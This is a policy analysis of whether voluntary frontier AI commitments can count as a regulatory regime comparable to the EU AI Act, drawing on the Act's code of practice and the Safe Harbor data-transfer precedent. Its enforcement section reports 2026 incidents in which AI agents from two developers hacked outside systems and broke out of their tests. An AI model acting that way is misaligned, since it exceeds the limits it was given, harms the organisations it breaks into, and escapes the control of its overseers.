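# Whether voluntary frontier AI commitments can count as a comparable regulatory regime

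## What it means to judge a foreign regime comparable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have tried to limit the severe risks of these models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, in different ways. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required developers to make, although a few American states have passed their own statutes. Many of the promises and several of the statutes centre on safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

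One government treats another's regime as comparable when it accepts the foreign rules in place of its own. Such judgements are routine in other fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether a foreign country oversees its airlines to international standards, and can keep that country's airlines out if it does not. In AI, such a judgement could decide whether developers from a country that relies on voluntary commitments may sell in one that regulates by law, or whether the first country may join a group of states with common rules.

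### Regulatory arbitrage

The question arises from a fear of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues from incentives that states could make this worse. A government that expects lax regulation to give its firms an edge may loosen its rules, and others may follow in a race to the bottom.

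People who want fewer rules also invoke this fear. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and has argued that even modest compliance duties could harm US national security. The paper is sceptical and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. If the threat of flight is real, though, it supports either easing rules to keep developers at home or closing the market to products from places that have no such rules.

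A strict state can more simply apply its own law to everyone who sells there, as the EU does with the AI Act. Recital 22 extends the Act to providers abroad who intend their systems' output to be used in the Union, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses this recital as a guard against circumvention. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, adds that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly.

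The rules in the developer's home country still matter for two reasons. First, a European authority has to learn about training and testing that happen on another continent, and a competent regulator there is much closer to them. Second, a country can suffer from the misuse of a foreign model even if it refuses to buy it. Trager and colleagues note that thieves can copy a model, and that an attacker could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed.

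Shutting out products from lax jurisdictions also requires a market that developers would hate to lose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says Britain's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight". It considers a London Effect less likely than a Brussels Effect, in which firms adopt EU rules far beyond the EU because they want to sell in the EU. A small country might therefore get more from joining a club than from running a comparability test on its own.

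### A proposal to certify jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues offer the clearest AI version of such a test. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms or individual AI projects. Participating states would first agree on minimum standards. The organization would then examine whether a state had adopted those standards in statute and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess whether the state's system achieved defined outcomes. That last idea comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses countries on eleven "immediate outcomes" as well as on their written rules.

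Under jurisdictional certification, participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export advanced chips to those places. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these trade restrictions, from a strong version, in which a country must write them into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Normally, punishing a defector takes political will, and each state would prefer that another did it. The strong version makes punishment the default, so states would have to act together to avoid it.

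The 2023 proposal sketches what the standards might demand of each state, and the demands are heavy. A state would license three things:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations, a figure that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved;
- the firms that train such models, which would have to show adequate security and a record of compliance;
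- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

National regulators would inspect firms. Trager and colleagues prefer this to international inspection because an inspector who sees how a leading developer trains its models also learns its secrets, which rival states would want. A state without the means to inspect could ask the international body to do the technical work, but would still have to provide the legal penalties itself.

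Trager and colleagues cite aviation and finance as evidence that certification of this type can work. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Compliance with the FATF's forty recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The aviation figure measures an outcome people care about, but better aircraft surely explain much of the improvement. The FATF figure counts countries that have adopted the recommended measures, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a note that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

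The 2023 paper also considers a smaller club of aligned countries that set standards for themselves. Such a club could start sooner, and its members would share sensitive information more readily, but it would have less legitimacy elsewhere. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that even a few major players could begin. Whoever applied the test would need criteria that fit friends and rivals alike, because import bans appear compatible with world trade law, according to the 2023 paper, only if they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

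On the face of it, voluntary commitments fit the proposal badly. Certificates would be held by countries, so a government that presented its developers' promises as its regime would be offering something it does not control. The proposal also presumes that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate. In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought it likely that licensing and liability regimes would emerge within a few years, but this has not happened at the US federal level. Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI safety requirements, describes a federal approach that in November 2026 still favoured voluntary safeguards, with several bipartisan bills for mandatory rules not yet law. The country with the most frontier developers would therefore be seeking certification on the basis of company promises and a handful of state statutes.

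No certification scheme or other comparability test between countries appears to be in force for frontier AI. The closest equivalent is within the United States. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes provisions in California, New York and Illinois that let a state agency recognise qualifying federal laws, regulations or guidance. Developers may then comply with those instead of the corresponding state requirements. California and New York allow this only for reporting critical safety incidents, while Illinois also allows it for duties concerning safety frameworks. Internationally, there has so far been only talk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

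### The legal-force test and the outcome test

A jurisdiction uses an equivalence test to decide whether another's rules can substitute for its own. Two kinds of test matter for voluntary commitments. A legal-force test requires the foreign rules to be binding and enforceable, while an outcome test requires the foreign arrangements to achieve the same level of protection, whatever their form.

In a hypothetical case, Country A's law requires developers to test every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. Country B has no such law, but its only frontier developer, Larch, has publicly promised to run the same tests and hold back models on the same terms. Independent scientists carry out the tests, Larch publishes the results, and in five years it has not released a model that failed. Country B asks Country A to accept this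 arrangement as comparable.

Country B's arrangement is not comparable under a legal-force test, because Larch could stop its testing tomorrow without breaking any law. It might be comparable under an outcome test, since on the evidence so far people are as safe from Larch's models as from those of Country A's own developers. A cautious judge would still want to know how Larch behaved when a rival was about to overtake it, and what would happen if a second company set up in Country B and made no commitments.

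The outcome test can be harder to pass than the legal-force test. Suppose Country C has copied Country A's statute word for word, fines included, but has never hired anyone to enforce it. Its rules may well pass a legal-force test, since they are binding and a court could enforce them, but they protect nobody. The jurisdictional certification proposal addresses this by requiring enforcement capacity, and probably outcomes, as well as statutory adoption. Larch's promise would fail under that proposal however good its record, because it is not a statute.

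Outcome tests are harder to apply to frontier AI than to aviation, where regulators can count crashes. The harms that AI safety frameworks address are meant never to happen, so a few years without them are weak evidence that the precautions work. In practice, whoever assesses comparability would have to look at evidence about the precautions themselves, such as whether the developer ran safety tests, how hard those tests were and whether it acted on bad results. A voluntary regime can supply that evidence, but only if somebody other than the developer can check it.

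Researchers who compare regimes also have to decide what to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves voluntary industry commitments out of its survey, with one exception, because their issuer "holds no governance mandate". This exclusion is not a finding about safety, but it shows how a definition can rule out voluntary commitments before anyone has looked at what the companies do.

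### Five questions for each regime

Dividing the judgement into parts makes it easier to compare arrangements as different as a press release and a regulation. The list below is new and has no official standing, but it draws on criteria from equivalence tests in other fields.

1. Scope: which models and which risks do the rules cover?
2. Substance: what must a developer do?
3. Legal force: whom do the rules bind, and does the law bind them?
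4. Supervision and sanctions: who checks, and what follows a breach?
5. Permanence: who can withdraw the rules or change them?

Voluntary commitments come closest to statutes on substance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. They agree only in general terms, since two developers can each publish a framework and set very different limits in it. CSIS places the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal among the lightest of the nine.

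The EU regime and the American bills differ more in scope. The EU regime covers smaller models and adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, whereas the bills define catastrophe by high thresholds of deaths or economic damage. Voluntary commitments are further limited because they cover only the companies that made them.

Two regimes can have similar content without having similar legal force. *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the AI Act with several non-binding frameworks. It finds shared concepts but concludes that following the frameworks will often not be enough to comply with the Act.

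As for supervision, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. He observed that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not be as credible. The comparison fits a developer that grades its own safety tests. It applies less where outsiders run the tests, even if no law requires outside testing.

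Statutes can be impermanent too. A company can usually revise its promise alone, while a legislature has to pass a new act, but a higher authority can also override a statute. The US administration has pressed for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign government that relied on one of those laws would have to consider whether the law would survive.

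### From bare pledge to binding content

Legal force comes in degrees, and four levels cover most of the range. The lowest is a bare pledge. A company that breaks one faces criticism from the public, its customers and perhaps its own staff, but no legal consequence.

At the next step, the pledge is still voluntary, but the law treats it as a public statement that others may rely on. A consumer protection authority may then be able to act against a company whose conduct contradicts its pledge. The authority can punish only the deception, so a company that openly withdraws its pledge before changing course may avoid a penalty. Trager and colleagues see significant limitations in existing American consumer protection and tort law as a remedy for AI harms.

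A stricter kind of regime requires developers by statute to write a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does. According to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, the EU, California and New York all require this of developers of advanced general-purpose models. A developer that violates its framework then breaks the law, although it still writes much of that framework itself.

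At the top, the statute or a regulator acting under it specifies which tests a developer must run, what level of risk is too high, and what the developer must do when a model exceeds that level. A regime can combine these last two steps, since a law may prescribe the headings of a framework and leave the developer to set the limits under each.

A legal-force test excludes a purely voluntary pledge and accepts a statute that specifies what developers must do. The hard cases fall in between, such as a company that is legally required to follow its own framework but may lower the framework's standards whenever it likes. How much that duty requires depends largely on the company. An outcome test can in principle accept an arrangement on any of the four steps, but the lower the step, the more whoever applies the test must rely on the developer's record and on a guess about how long it will keep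 its commitments.

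## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious benchmark for a comparability test, because it binds developers and covers more models and harms than any American state law. The Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice describes in detail how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of these models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026.

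### Which models the Act covers

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the AI Office regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

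Stricter duties apply to systemic-risk models. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other firms build on the model.

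That definition would be hard to apply to a new model, so the Act adds a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that in May 2026 three models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's lower threshold means its presumption covers all of them. The power to designate matters because training methods keep improving, and a smaller model may come to match today's largest. A foreign law with a fixed threshold and no power to designate could resemble the EU's when it passed but cover much less a few years later.

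### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act contains the additional duties for systemic-risk models. RGPD's *Article 55* gives the wording of the first two. In outline, a developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
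- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not prescribe a particular test or define an unacceptable level of risk. It is still more demanding than a law that only requires a developer to follow its own safety framework. A developer could fully comply with a weak framework and still violate Article 55 if the Commission concluded that the developer had not mitigated a systemic risk.

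### How the code of practice works

The EU wrote the Act's duties broadly because generative AI was new at the time, and left the detail to a code that would be easier to update. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code in consultation with industry, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, Safety and Security, is for the few that make systemic-risk models.

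The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. This gave signing its legal value, because developers could now rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories adhere to the code. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means and report the measures they have taken. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about what they do.

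A developer can sign some chapters and not others, but it then loses the benefit of the code for those it leaves out. It can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. An update does not bind existing signatories automatically, because the Commission will invite them to sign the new text.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that even adherence was not conclusive evidence of compliance. European harmonised standards will give developers stronger assurance once they exist. Under *Article 55*, a developer that meets such a standard is presumed to conform to the duties it covers.

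### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that matters most for frontier AI (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to start by writing a safety framework. For each model, the signatory then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. It must add safeguards where needed and secure the model against theft. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, assigns responsibility for risks within the company and keeps records.

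The code covers risks including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Each signatory defines the tiers of risk it will accept and must justify them. The code is detailed about process, but in deciding how safe is safe enough, developers keep much of the discretion they have under a voluntary framework.

It leaves much less discretion over incidents. According to CSIS, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

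- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days if it is a serious breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days if it damages health, property or the environment, or violates fundamental rights.

The signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents they did not notice, for example by monitoring the press and giving users a way to report problems.

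External evaluation was more contentious. The Act allows developers to evaluate their own models. The code also requires signatories to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, but Bengio, who led the work on technical mitigations, argued that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could be broad, since few organisations can test a frontier model properly.

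The Commission may in practice treat this part of the code as law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act requires outside experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS reads the Act differently, but if the Commission holds to Virkkunen's view, a developer that refuses to sign may have to meet much of the code anyway.

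### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms far from the frontier. The list has shrunk since the start, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories. The Commission does not explain the difference.

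Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. As of January 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These four non-signatories remain subject to the Act if they place general-purpose models on the EU market.

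### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not compel developers to do anything. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as a result, the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 after four or five meetings with the company, although OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which relied on voluntary cooperation, had already tested Mythos. A test based on legal force would have ranked the EU above Britain that month, even though British officials knew more about the model.

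The Commission gained new powers on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91, and if these are insufficient it may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion.

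So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It sent the first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

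Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Commission's first step may therefore have been mild in legal force as well as in tone.

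The most serious exchange followed tests in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*; a regulator without legal powers could only have asked the companies again.

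On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This limits what any incident-reporting law can achieve, because developers cannot report what they do not know.

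A request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, although several outlets called these exchanges an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory model evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the rules for models.

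The Commission may also lack the authority to act on the summer's incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and the models escaped during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the EU will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports this view because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. If the courts disagreed, the EU's benchmark would not cover incidents of this kind, about which some frontier developers have made voluntary promises.

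Enforcement capacity is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The EU therefore has much more capacity than a country that adopts the same law without hiring anyone to enforce it, but its team is still small for overseeing companies that release new models every few months.

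### Does the EU rely on pledges too?

A government that relies on voluntary commitments could argue that the EU does much the same. The most detailed European safety rules are in a code of practice that no company has to sign and any signatory may leave. Industry helped shape the code, and developers set their own risk tiers under it. If the EU is content with promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, it seems unfair to reject the same companies' promises when the US or UK government presents them.

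The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding obligations under the AI Act. A developer that withdraws from the code must still evaluate its models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems, and the Commission can still fine it if it does not. It must also find another way to prove that it complies. Meta, which did not sign the code, has been in this position from the start. By contrast, a developer that withdraws from a purely voluntary commitment has no further obligations under that commitment.

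This defeats the argument on legal force, but it does not settle how much the EU demands in substance. The Commission has not yet published a decision on what counts as "alternative adequate means", so it is unclear whether a developer that has not signed the code must match it closely or can do noticeably less. A strict reading would make the code the benchmark in practice for foreign regimes too, whereas a loose one would make it harder to argue that serious company commitments fall short in substance.

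The Act gives such commitments a limited role. A developer that has not signed the code could submit its own safety framework to the Commission as evidence that it meets Article 55. Under the third draft of the code, alternative approaches deserved recognition if developers could show equal or better safety outcomes with less burden. This outcome test applies to companies that the Commission can already fine. It does not allow a foreign government to offer the same framework as a replacement for EU supervision.

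### Company frameworks compared with the code

There is some evidence that the documents themselves are similar. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public safety frameworks with the measures in the Safety and Security chapter. CSIS reports that they found a great deal of alignment, and sees this as a sign of global coherence in how companies and governments approach frontier AI.

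The finding supports the case for voluntary commitments on substance, but less than it might seem. CSIS also points out that the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft many of these texts, so the language would probably be similar whatever the companies did in practice. Frameworks also partly describe intentions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes the code's requirement that a framework describe "implemented and planned processes and measures", so a company could match the code's text with a plan it has yet to carry out.

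Evidence about conduct is less encouraging. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A company might test without reporting it, but an outside judge could hardly give credit for that. OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks and signed the code before their models broke out of tests in 2026. These failures show that a judge who compared only the documents would have missed something important, though they do not prove that either company broke the code.

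### No equivalence clause for foreign rules

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models appears to contain no clause letting the Commission accept another country's rules in place of the EU's. It instead requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes of practice. Foreign practice can thus influence what the EU asks of developers, but they cannot avoid their EU duties by obeying the law at home, let alone by keeping a voluntary commitment they made there.

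The Act comes closest to recognising foreign regimes in Article 39, which concerns the bodies that check whether certain high-risk AI systems conform to the Act. A body established in a non-EU country may carry out these checks if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The Article does not cover frontier models, which these bodies do not certify. Even where it applies, it recognises only the foreign inspectors, so an American body approved under Article 39 would still check products against European law.

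## Company pledges under EU data protection law

The AI Act seems to give the Commission no way to accept another country's rules for frontier models, but EU data protection law has had such a procedure since the 1990s. For most of the time since 2000, the Commission has used it to let American companies receive Europeans' personal data based on the companies' own promises. The EU's highest court has struck down two of these arrangements, and in the first ruling it explained when a company's promise can count towards a country's level of protection.

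The procedure ends in an adequacy decision, the Commission's finding that a foreign country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies may then send data there without further authorisation. They have other options, such as standard contractual clauses, but Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) describes an adequacy decision as by far the simplest and broadest. The rules were originally in a 1995 directive and are now in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

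### How Safe Harbor made a promise enforceable

In 2000 the United States had no general federal privacy law to put before the Commission. The two sides agreed on Safe Harbor instead. The US Department of Commerce published a set of privacy principles after consulting industry and the public, and the Commission accepted that companies following them gave adequate protection. No company had to join. The judgment that later ended the scheme, the CJEU's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), sets out what a company did if it wanted to:

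- it stated publicly that it followed the principles;
- it sent the Department a letter, signed by a corporate officer, describing its privacy policy and how it verified its own compliance;
- it named an independent body that would hear complaints, and the US authority that could act against it for unfair or deceptive practices;
- it renewed the certification every year.

For most companies that authority was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce and does not mention the privacy principles. As the FTC applies it, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This covers a company that says it follows the principles but does not, and one that falsely claims to be certified. The false claim of certification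 is easier to prove, because the FTC only has to compare it with the Department's list.

The company therefore decides what to promise, and the FTC can bring a case if the company breaks that promise. For a first breach, the FTC typically obtains only an order requiring the company to change its conduct. It can seek civil penalties if the company then violates the order.

European authorities could still suspend transfers to a company that an American body had found in breach. They could also do so without such a finding, but only if a breach was substantially likely, the American enforcer seemed unlikely to deal with it in time, and further transfers risked grave and imminent harm.

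### What the Court required in Schrems I

Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner in June 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to servers in the United States, and he argued that American law and practice did not protect it from the authorities there. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate in its Safe Harbor decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) declared that decision invalid in October 2015, in the judgment known as Schrems I.

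The directive did not define "adequate", so the Court had to define it. It held that a foreign country must in fact ensure, "by reason of its domestic law or its international commitments", protection that is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. The country's means may differ from the EU's, provided that they "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission must look at both the content of the rules and the practice that ensures compliance. After a favourable decision, it must check whether the finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt.

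This standard combines a test of legal force with a test of outcomes. A country with a good statute that nobody enforces would fail because its means are not effective in practice. A country whose companies behave well only out of goodwill would probably fail too, because the protection does not come from its law. The CJEU has applied the same standard even to a proposed binding treaty. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Case Law Digest* (2021) quotes the requirement of practical effectiveness from the Court's opinion on an agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada.

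In paragraph 81 of Schrems I, the CJEU held that a country's use of self-certification by companies "is not in itself contrary" to the requirement that protection come from domestic law or international commitments. Its reliability depends, however, on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that make it possible to identify and punish breaches in practice. Voluntary promises can therefore be part of an adequate regime, but only if a public system enforces them, and a clean record would not be enough if nobody could detect a breach.

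Paragraph 81 states a principle that the Court did not apply. The Court did not decide whether the FTC's supervision of Safe Harbor companies was adequate, or whether the privacy principles were. A government could cite the paragraph to show that self-certification is permissible, but not to show that the American version met the EU standard.

Safe Harbor was struck down because it did not protect the data from the US government. Its principles bound only self-certified companies, and the requirements of national security, public interest and law enforcement overrode them. If American law conflicted with the principles, a company had to obey the law. The Commission's decision contained no finding that American rules limited the government's access to the data, or that Europeans had an effective legal remedy against that access. The FTC could not provide such a remedy because it dealt with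 commercial conduct and had no authority over surveillance.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The Commission also had doubts about the commercial side. According to the CJEU, 3,246 companies held certificates in September 2013, and two months later the Commission concluded that a significant number of them did not comply, or did not fully comply, with the principles. It found structural weaknesses in transparency and enforcement, and observed that any gap in American enforcement shifted responsibility to European authorities and to the companies that relied on the scheme. Its earlier assessment reports dated from 2002 and 2004, so the problems may have gone on for years before it described them.

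The Commission did not revoke its decision after finding this. It said that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but that revocation would hurt the companies that used it. It opened talks with the American authorities instead, and the scheme was still running when the Court ended it two years later. A duty to review is worth less if the reviewer thinks withdrawal would do too much harm, and a comparability decision on frontier AI, backed by a few very large developers, could be even harder to withdraw.

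Kuner, a scholar of data protection law, argues in *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems* that the judgment illustrates a tendency in EU data protection law to favour legalistic mechanisms over protection in practice. Paragraph 81 of the judgment is evidence against this view, since its test is whether offenders are caught and punished. But the litigation has been almost entirely about surveillance, and no European court appears to have examined in depth how often certified companies broke the principles.

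The current scheme does not make this easy to find out. In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reports how Alex Greenstein, who runs the scheme at the US Department of Commerce, described the path of a complaint at a conference in November 2026. A complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and then possibly to binding arbitration. Only serious misconduct that these steps leave unresolved reaches the FTC. Greenstein meant this as reassurance, and early settlement is surely good for complainants. But it also means that a small number of FTC cases could reflect either good compliance or weak detection.

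### Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework

The Commission replaced Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield, which also relied on companies certifying themselves. Scott (2026) explains in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the US government went further this time to meet European demands. Schrems challenged Privacy Shield too, and the CJEU struck it down in 2020 in Schrems II. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to US surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress.

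The third attempt, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, followed an executive order in which President Biden restricted surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Parliament advised against the new adequacy decision, but its advice was not binding. Companies still certify themselves, and Neal Gerber Eisenberg's *The Impact of Trump v. Slaughter on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* confirms that the FTC remains the principal enforcer under Section 5. The method of enforcing companies' own pledges has thus survived two annulments. Duball reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, which shows that companies find the framework useful but not that they comply with it.

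Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. The court, which ranks below the CJEU, dismissed his case in September 2025. It repeated that the United States did not have to offer identical protection, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* explains that the court also accepted that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, as long as judicial review followed. The court found that the Data Protection Review Court could provide that review.

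Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). In May 2026, Scott expected the CJEU to hear arguments no earlier than the end of the year, and in mid-November Latombe was still waiting for a ruling. The adequacy decision remained in force on 1 December 2026, according to Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026).

### The dispute over the FTC's independence

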